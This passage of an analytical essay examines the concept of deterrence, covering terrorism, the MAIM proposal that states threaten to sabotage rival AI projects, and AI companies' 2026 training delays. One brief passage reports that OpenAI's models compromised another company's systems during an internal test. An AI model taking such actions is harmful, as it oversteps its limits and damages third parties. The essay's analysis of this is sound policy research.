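Wilner defended a different mixture, of deterrence and destruction, in *Fencing in Warfare*. Critics had said that a state cannot logically deter a group it is trying to destroy. He replied that a state can also threaten the many other people involved in terrorism, and that it can deter an enemy from a particular kind of warfare while fighting that enemy. He is right that a state can do both at once, but deterrence and destruction are still separate achievements. If a state kills six members of a group and the other four decide against using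 poison gas, it has deterred only those four.

The defenders' second argument, that a narrow term hides useful tools, has some historical support. Glenn Snyder, who separated denial from punishment, included "the promise of a reward" among the means of deterrence, in a passage that De Spiegeleire and colleagues quote at the start of their study. Officials who think only of air strikes may well overlook clerics and negotiators.

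The same study suggests, however, that people can find these tools without calling them deterrence. In October 2019 its researchers held workshops in The Hague and Kyiv, each with about 50 participants. The participants considered four possible futures for Russia and came up with more than 300 practical options for dissuasion. The workshops did not compare the options by cost or likely effect, so many may be useless.

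The word "deterrence" may matter more for funding. When a defence ministry builds its strategy around deterrence, people who run other programmes have an incentive to describe their work that way. This is a reason to distrust any total the ministry publishes for deterrence spending.

Sin replies that applying the term precisely can cure the vagueness. Besides separating tactic from strategy, he asks governments to state what outcome they want and which measure is supposed to produce it. Evidence could contradict a claim such as "Threats of reprisal will stop this group from bombing stations." If the government in the example had made such a claim about each measure, it would have credited threats of reprisal with preventing two of the ten attacks.

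The remedy works if people follow it, but it is easy to lapse. Sin defines deterring terrorism as a tactic as manipulating a group's "decision and/or capability" to engage in particular activities. Because the definition includes "and/or capability", killing a bomb-maker would count as deterrence, yet a few pages later Sin warns readers not to confuse defeat with deterrence. A busy minister could easily make the same mistake, since even a specialist writing about precision made it.

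### Separate names for separate mechanisms

The newest proposals concern denial, but most would apply equally well to deterrence. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces part of the confusion to two traditions. Naval strategists use "denial" to mean restricting an enemy's freedom of movement, often by surprise, while deterrence theorists use it to mean deterrence by denial, which usually involves letting the enemy see the defences. A secret minefield can therefore deny a strait to an enemy fleet without deterring it. Zilincik admits that his earlier article with Sweijs added to the confusion by overlooking this difference.

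He sees three possible solutions. Scholars could agree on one concept that serves both traditions, but it might become too broad to be useful. They could replace the old word with more specific ones, but people would have to give up familiar language. Or they could keep the word and state their assumptions each time they use it. He would try the third option last, because people who have to make quick decisions seldom have time for the details.

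Stating the mechanism behind a claim of success is more practical than he suggests, because it takes only a few words. The government in the example could report that threats of reprisal stopped two attacks, guards one, the clerics' condemnation one, talks one, arrests three and the loss of the bomb-maker two. Readers could then add up the cases that fit their own definition of deterrence.

This should give each side most of what it wants. Sin would get a separate listing for defeat, and Zilincik and Sweijs would get different names for measures that work differently. Governments could still use every tool Wilner wanted them to use. Wilner could still disagree with Trager and Zagorcheva about whether the clerics' case is deterrence, and their disagreement wouldn't affect the count of arrests.

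Separate labels would not remove every difficulty. Broul's (2021) master's thesis, *From nuclear bombs to decentralized threats*, points out that the categories in existing typologies of terrorism deterrence are often not mutually exclusive, so researchers who use them may count the same case twice. A report would need one category for attacks that two measures stopped together and another for attacks that stopped for unknown reasons, which in practice would probably be the largest.

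## Is threatening to sabotage AI projects deterrence?

Naming the mechanism is also useful when a policy has no successes to count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states can deter one another from developing dangerous AI, and it introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

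Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might bring disaster on everyone, so rivals would have reason to fear any project to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and this prospect to discourage states from trying.

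Governments, above all those of the United States and China, would threaten to damage one another's AI projects, starting with covert interference and escalating, if that fails, to open attack and even wider hostilities. They want to prevent a rival from seeking dominance through AI. The clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves rather than merely assisting human researchers.

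Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that such a standoff is already forming and will be the default. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they could not tell whether this was a forecast or a recommendation. In a comment on their article, a reader who defended the Hendrycks paper admitted that it could have been clearer, but took it to be both. On this reading, states can currently watch and cripple one another's AI projects, and should try to keep it that way.

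There is little public sign of the standoff. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asked why no threats or sabotage were visible yet, apart from export controls. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND from early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither the American nor the Chinese side seemed to be thinking this way. Covert sabotage could be going on without outsiders knowing, but a threat can deter a government only if that government has received it or at least thought of it. There may also be no attempt to build superintelligence to deter yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

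### The threat and the act

A threat that makes a state hold back is deterrence, while sabotage that stops a project is disruption. Descriptions of the same strategy differ in whether they mention the threat or the sabotage itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, says rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes the strategy, writes in a summary that a bid for dominance meets "the threat of preventive sabotage".

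Suppose a state values a successful recursion at 100, a failed one at −20 and holding back at 10, the same numbers as in the railway example. It goes ahead if it expects an even chance of success, but holds back if it expects sabotage to cut that chance to 20%. Holding back for that reason is deterrence by denial, and it happens without any attack. If the state has never heard of its rival's plans, or thinks its rival is bluffing, it still expects an even chance and goes ahead. If the rival then wrecks the project, it has disrupted the project after failing to deter the state. In both cases there is no superintelligence that year, so someone could write that MAIM had worked.

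The promise of stability depends on deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a world in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". If states kept attempting it and rivals kept sabotaging the attempts, the result would be ongoing conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues also forecast that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". That forecast is about disruption, but it supports the hope of deterrence, because a threat is easier to believe when the state making it would want to carry it out anyway.

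But deterrence, unlike disruption, depends on what the developer believes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work. Each must think that its project risks sabotage or a wider military conflict, which mostly requires believing that its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy will not expect anyone to attack over it.

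Estimates of whether MAIM will work can also mix the two. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack American AI projects and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He recognises that the United States might decide not to race because it expected attacks. That would be the clearest success for deterrence, but it does not fit his second step, which requires an attack.

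### Stopping work that has already begun

A threat meant to end behaviour that has already started is compellence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) adds a second distinction, that deterrence has failed once a state has used force, whereas compellence can include some force. She notes that this is a Western view, and that Russia treats deterrence as a continuum that extends into conflict.

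By these standards, a warning not to begin a recursion is deterrence and a demand to shut one down is compellence, but it is hard to know when a recursion has begun. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents are now so important in AI engineering that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible. Suppose a laboratory automates 60% of its research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after, and a rival sends it the same warning each year. The rival is at first asking the laboratory not to do something new, but by the third year it may be asking the laboratory to give up something it uses every day.

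Demands for inspection are compellence, because they require a rival to act. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to make rivals open their projects to inspectors, so that states don't have to rely on spying alone. MIRI found this argument circular, because a state would already need to know what its rival is doing in order to threaten to punish a particular step. Without that knowledge, it would have to threaten things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, and rivals would have reason to resist that as blackmail.

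The plan's gradual escalation is harder to classify. A state that begins with a small act of sabotage to show that it is serious has disrupted something. If the other side then stops, that is compellence. If it finishes the current project but decides against a more ambitious one, the sabotage has deterred the second project, much as Davis and Jenkins described punishing an enemy now to deter it "next time".

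It also matters whose mind the threat is meant to change. Private firms do most AI development, and Lonergan notes that their interests may differ from their governments' and that they may be the ones a state has to deter. Suppose China threatened the United States and Washington ordered a company to cancel a project. The threat would have influenced the government, but the company might still want to continue and have stopped only because it was ordered to.

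### Conditions that MAIM may not meet

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis listed seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on Mazarr's earlier work, and doubted that MAIM met most of them.

| Condition | The doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A developer can approach it in steps too small to justify a response |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | Even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign governments see less |
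| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | AI abilities tend to advance together, so safe and dangerous work are hard to separate |
| The deterrer is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it |
| The deterrer is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation, though starting small may demonstrate resolve |
| The cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small cost compared with a chance of world dominance |
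| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Fear of failure might restrain leaders, but fear of a rival might drive them on |

The fourth and sixth conditions together weaken the case for deterrence the most. Abecassis observed that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He also mentioned tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly, though he called this a limited sample. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow AI but not halt it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers match today's most advanced AI without enormous data centres.

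The state in the example goes ahead if 100p − 20(1 − p) is greater than the 10 it gets from holding back, where p is its chance of success. That means it goes ahead if p is greater than 25%, so sabotage has to push its chance of success below 25% to deter it. If success is worth 1,000, as a chance of dominating the world might be, the threshold falls to about 3%, and even sabotage that stopped nine projects in ten would not be enough.

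Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made an even simpler objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme or has it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead. In the example, setting the payoffs for both failure and holding back to zero makes going ahead worth 100p, which is positive however small p is.

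Denial can therefore deter a state only if trying and failing would leave it worse off than holding back. MIRI concluded that the threat would need to include broader punishment, such as attacks unrelated to AI, which is more dangerous. The alternative is to make holding back more attractive. A state that expects to lose to a rival if it holds back, and values that outcome at −50, will go ahead even if it is certain to fail, because it values failure at only −20. To hold back, it would need to believe that its rival was holding back too. Delaney thinks China might agree to this, since a government worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

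Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat was believable. As Mazarr later summarised their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. If one side reached superintelligence first, it could prevent the attack. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) made the related argument that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM assumes.

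Wildeford and Delaney added that a state might deter its rivals from sabotaging its AI projects. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war, and if American officials knew this, they would have little reason to take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

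Lonergan suspects that the aim is wrong, because preventing the development of superintelligence is harder than preventing particular military uses of AI. Nobody can describe the future system precisely enough to forbid it or say what would show that a rival was close to building it. If everyone thinks it would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to deter them. She accepts that a state could threaten the chips, energy and facilities that AI development depends on. MIRI reached a similar view and wants red lines drawn much earlier, around chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, which governments could see.

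### No second strike

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a specific weakness, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in a formal model. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. It has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons, which would win it a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers a retaliation that costs it D. The attempt itself costs I. The strike is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, which is zero when

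V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The state attacks only if the prize exceeds this threshold. If D is 1,000, I is 10 and the strike has a 50% chance of working, the prize has to exceed 1,020. If the chance is 1%, it has to exceed 100,000. Weapons that can survive an attack and hit back therefore deter because almost no prize is large enough to justify attacking.

In the model's race to human-level AI, the loser has no such weapon. The winner either controls the AI and dominates everyone else, or loses control of it and ruins everyone, including the loser. Either way, the loser can't credibly threaten to retaliate afterwards. Anyone who wants to stop the winner has to act before the race ends, which is why MAIM relies on striking first.

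Mazarr regards this as a reason to reject MAIM. He writes that it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects and society resilient enough that an attacker could not expect to get away with it. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to protect AI projects, to "deter artificial intelligence (AI)–fueled conflict". Both proposals treat sabotage as one of the things to be deterred, whereas MAIM uses it as the means of deterrence.

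### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

The fullest defence came from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing for superintelligence, since poor intelligence and sudden advances would tempt states to strike early with or without MAIM. Their proposals, which include agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and inspection, are meant to make early strikes less likely. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less effective against Mazarr, who proposes an alternative for the same dangerous world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or a race carried the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

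Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the doubt that governments would ever act by arguing that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI and that preparing to disrupt it is part of their job. They add that attacking a data centre may seem unthinkable now, but MAD would have seemed so in 1930. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", answering that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Neither side's point affects whether threatening sabotage counts as deterrence, since deterrence is a form of coercion and a state can also disrupt a project in self-defence.

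MAIM's proponents reply that critics wrongly judge it as a threat of retaliation, like MAD, when it "represents AI preemption", comparable to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. States would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. This answers the objection that there is no second strike, but it makes MAIM more like disruption, because preempting a nuclear programme means damaging work that a government has already decided to do.

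Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible. This is right for denial, since a state that expects its project to fail doesn't need to know who will cause the failure, but it does not hold for the rest of the plan. They also say that if other communication breaks down, early attacks can signal that a developer has crossed a line. A developer who doesn't know who attacked, or mistakes the damage for an accident, cannot tell whose line it crossed or how to satisfy the attacker.

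They answer that a recursion is a red line, and that most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also say a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Like the interior minister's argument, this doesn't show that the threat worked. The grid may have survived because its attackers were afraid, or because nobody able to take it down wanted to.

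MAIM's supporters do not accept that the policy fails if a rival races anyway. They argue that the rival might choose less risky methods, would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These effects could be useful. Supporters still expect that, in practice, a state threatened with sabotage would not race at all costs. But if restraint, a slower race and an openly hostile race all count in favour of the policy, its supporters risk stretching the word "deterrence" so far that their claim becomes hard to disprove, as happened with the broadest claims about deterring terrorism.

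Finally, they see deterrence as a route to cooperation, since wary rivals would accept limits only if someone could detect and stop violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence might buy time for cooperation, but warn that it could also create so much hostility that rivals won't cooperate.

### Where the word fits

Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as "the process of shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior". This is wider than the definition used here, because it covers making someone act or stop as well as making them hold back. Even so, a stopped project counts as a success under their definition only if someone changed their behaviour because of what they feared.

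| What happens | Term on the strict definition | Deterrence on Hendrycks and Khoja's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A state never starts a recursion because it expects sabotage to succeed | Deterrence by denial | Yes |
| A state never starts one because it fears wider attacks | Deterrence by punishment | Yes |
| A state turns to a less risky way of developing AI | Deterrence from one method, with displacement to another | Yes |
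| A state shuts down a recursion after a warning | Compellence | Yes |
| A state admits inspectors under threat | Compellence | Yes |
| A state races on but spends heavily on protection | None, since it has not given up the bid | Yes |
| Sabotage wrecks a project | Disruption | Only if it changes what someone does next |

The core of MAIM could therefore be deterrence in the strict sense, if a state that is able and otherwise willing to start a recursion decides not to. The inspections and demands to halt count as deterrence only under the wider definition. The sabotage itself fits neither definition, except through its effect on later decisions.

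The first practical consequence is that a government that wants to deter a rival has to reveal roughly what it can do, and the rival can use that knowledge to protect itself. A government that wants to disrupt a project gains from surprise, but a wholly secret capability might wreck the project without discouraging anyone from starting it. For compellence, the government also has to say who is making the demand and what would satisfy it. Even then the rival may refuse because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, opponents at home could portray negotiating under such a threat as giving in to blackmail.

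Deterrence also requires restraint from the state that makes the threat. If it sabotages ordinary AI research as well, or races towards superintelligence itself, its rival gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation. That is reasonable if a government trusts deterrence to keep its projects safe, but one that expects sabotage whatever it does will protect them as well as it can. A rival that has been relying on disruption will then have to attack harder or give up.

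## How would anyone know that an AI developer had been deterred?

MAIM is a plan for governments, but regulators, campaigners and litigants also hope to make AI companies hold back. When a company does, outsiders see only that a training run has not started, and they learn about as little from that as from a railway station where no bomb goes off. The company may have feared a penalty, or it may have lacked chips, changed its mind or moved the work into smaller experiments.

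### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

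*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that the company had acted proactively, not in response to an incident or a credible concern about one.

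On this account, a change in intent caused the delay. The worry about thieves doesn't make the delay deterrence, because someone who hopes to steal the weights doesn't want to stop Anthropic from training them.

Amodei's account gives a date, which terrorism researchers rarely have. If Anthropic had scheduled the run for November, it intended to act, so nobody has to infer its intent from troop movements or a coded message. But a delay, whatever the reason for it, is also displacement in time, so a regulator could claim at most to have deterred Anthropic from starting in November.

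### What an outsider might credit instead

An outsider looking for deterrence would probably start with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic therefore knew of a possible penalty and took it seriously, as deterrence requires.

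The connection with this run is weaker, because a consumer-protection agency deals mainly with products that people use, and nobody was using a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Fear of the FTC would more naturally explain that decision.

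The order of events is ambiguous too. Amodei had called for an industry slowdown in September, a month before the subpoenas became public, though the company may have known about the probe earlier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If he read it correctly, something changed within about a month, but several things happened in that time, including the completion of Anthropic's share sale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also notes that power was about to shift in Washington while calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

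The lawsuits that autumn created opposing incentives. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three rivals, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Fear of losing that case is a reason not to slow down, or at least not to do so together. On 12 November, nonprofits sued to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). That suit could have encouraged a delay, but probably not if Anthropic had made its decision in October. If a court had ordered the delay, it would have been disruption rather than deterrence.

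People without legal power were also putting pressure on the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If Anthropic had postponed the run because researchers threatened to resign, that would be deterrence by punishment, just as it would be if the threat were a fine. If it had postponed the run because their arguments persuaded Amodei, that would be changed intent.

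Lack of money is the easiest explanation to set aside. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about how AI companies would pay for their plans. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's summary. It then raised another $81 billion in its share sale, after the market had fallen, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

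A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, but a contract covering future years does not supply chips in November. The company had also released two new models that month, and serving their users may have taken chips it needed for pretraining. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that OpenAI was considering a voluntary safety pause while a shortage of computing capacity had made it stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI had then delayed a training run, either safety concerns or the shortage could plausibly have been the reason.

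There may also have been no training run ready to delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception. This is a fair point, but it applies better to an outright lie than to a generous description of a normal gap between runs.

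| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed intent, as Anthropic says | Earlier internal papers setting a safety standard that the company had not met | The run starts in January with the standard still unmet |
| Deterrence | Papers weighing the run against fines, damages or resignations | The company decided before it knew of the threat |
| Incapacity | Late chip deliveries, or customers using the chips meant for the run | Enough working chips stood ready in November |
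| Displacement to smaller work | Small experiments grew while the large run waited | Total research computing fell by about the size of the missing run |
| No run was due | A schedule without a November start | A dated plan and chips reserved for it |

The public evidence best supports the company's own explanation. Besides postponing the run, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. A company that was only short of chips would have had less reason to do this. But a company hoping to satisfy the FTC might have done the same, so the transfers do little to show whether Anthropic's intent had changed or it had been deterred.

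### How much the delay changes

Amodei partly confirms only one of the alternatives, displacement. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will change very little. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's next model could be several weeks late and AI could still become dangerous at almost the same time, if that timing depends mostly on research that never stopped.

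In the same model, a shorter wait that Anthropic is trying as an experiment matters more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If it did this for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait would repeat with each new model, unlike the postponed run. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

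These forecasts are very uncertain, and nobody can yet compare them with what happened. But they show why a researcher has to choose which outcome to measure before claiming success. If a threat of fines had caused the six-week delay, it would have deterred Anthropic from starting a large run in November but had almost no effect on the danger the fines were supposed to reduce. Metal detectors had a similar limitation when kidnappings replaced hijackings.

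### Fewer cases, more traces

Terrorism researchers can use records of thousands of attacks. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and a new rule against a dangerous kind of training has no history of violations to compare with a year without any.

Suppose the leading companies together start an average of ten large runs a year, but start only eight in the year after a new law. If starts were as random as the attacks in the earlier formula, there would be eight or fewer in a third of years even without the law. Researchers would need about 17 years of data before the law and almost as many after it to distinguish a 20% fall from chance at the usual threshold. Companies plan their runs, so starts may be more regular than this and a fall easier to detect, but the technology would change many times while researchers collected the data.

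AI development is already changing too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether a developer was deterred. The research group METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. A threat could therefore slow a company considerably and still leave it progressing faster than the year before.

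AI developers leave far more evidence than a secret terrorist cell. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Hundreds of employees may know the schedule, and some will later resign and talk. A company that goes public files a registration statement with a financial regulator, and once listed, it can expect shareholders to sue if it misleads them about a delay. Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, who could see the plan for a run before anyone cancels it. Anthropic has begun working with some.

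Mowshowitz describes most of the text in such registration statements as boilerplate. Lawyers may include a sentence about possible fines in every filing, so its presence is poor evidence that fear of fines changed a decision.

### What has made developers hold back

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 had a more visible cause than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments. During an internal test, the company's models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There was also preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

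OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Anthropic also postponed its largest run and kept working on a smaller scale. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but a careful company might do the same if it thought only the largest runs were dangerous.

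Deterrence could explain this pause too, since TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. But the incident would have been a reason to stop even without his threat. Crediting Sanders would require evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have carried on, or that it paused for longer because of him.

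Amodei believes that rewards also influence developers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would be an inducement, not a threat. The observation is Amodei's own, and he has a stake in the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

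Both men want to keep legal liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, but neither thinks it is enough. One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $200 billion sees a 1% chance that a run will cause $2 trillion of damage, and it could remove the risk by waiting, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, so waiting is worthwhile for society. But the company's own expected loss is only $2 billion, so fear of being sued would not make it wait. This argument is about incentives and does not measure how liability or fines have changed any developer's conduct.

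Export controls on chips would be a poor test of deterrence even if their effects were easy to measure. A Chinese laboratory that trains a small model because it cannot buy more chips has been incapacitated rather than deterred. The controls might deter a seller who has the chips but does not ship them for fear of prosecution. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead would not show that any Chinese developer had held back out of fear, though an official could cite it as a success for export controls.

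### Tests that could work

Laws that start on different dates would give researchers a comparison group. Suppose country A begins fining developers in 2027 for starting large runs without an outside safety review, and country B does so in 2028. In 2027 such runs fall from ten to four in A and from ten to seven in B. Something other than A's law presumably caused the fall of three in B, so the best estimate is that A's law caused three of the six-run fall in A. If B's runs drop again in 2028, when its own law takes effect, the estimate becomes more believable.

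The comparison can go wrong if companies hurry to start training runs before the law takes effect. If they normally start three runs a month, but start six in June and none in July, the law has only moved the July runs to June. A larger problem is that the same few companies operate in many places. Amodei wants American states to be free to go further than federal law, which might mean that laws start on different dates, but a company is unlikely to pretrain one model for California and another for Texas. Researchers could learn more from decisions that companies can make separately in each place, such as when to release a model.

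A company may obey a law because it thinks it should, so even a clear fall in violations would not prove that it feared punishment. A better test would leave the rule unchanged and raise only the fine for breaking it, as California did when it lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. If violations then fell further, the larger fine would be the likely reason, unless the government had also begun enforcing the rule more strictly.

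Internal documents released in court could show the decision itself. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and both of the autumn's cases concern whether and why companies might slow down. The most useful documents would be an October plan listing the chips reserved for November and a later memo explaining the postponement. Documents written before anyone expected a lawsuit are more trustworthy than later ones, whose writers may have had a judge in mind. The released documents will be as unrepresentative a sample as defendants on trial, because the most cautious companies may never be sued.

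Monitoring computing power could rule out several explanations more quickly. If the chips had not arrived, the company was unable to start. If they were all being used for smaller experiments, the work had shifted to those. If they stood idle, the restraint was real and expensive. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's computing commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, so it has good reason not to waste capacity. Outside measurements of electricity use might show that a data centre was busy, but finding out what it was doing would require inside access. Idle chips also would not show whether the company held back because it feared a fine or because it was worried about its model.

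Stating red lines in advance helps with that last problem, because it commits people to a reason before they know the result. OpenAI defined its "critical" level before it tested Astra, so outsiders can at least check that the evidence came before the pause. A regulator could do the same by announcing which kind of run would bring a penalty, how large it would be, and what it expected companies to do if there were no penalty.

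Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it published the security and alignment standard it has in mind before then, starting after meeting the standard or delaying further after missing it would support its account. Without a published standard, outsiders could fit either outcome to almost any explanation. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress begins, so people who suspect a political motive will also be watching the date.
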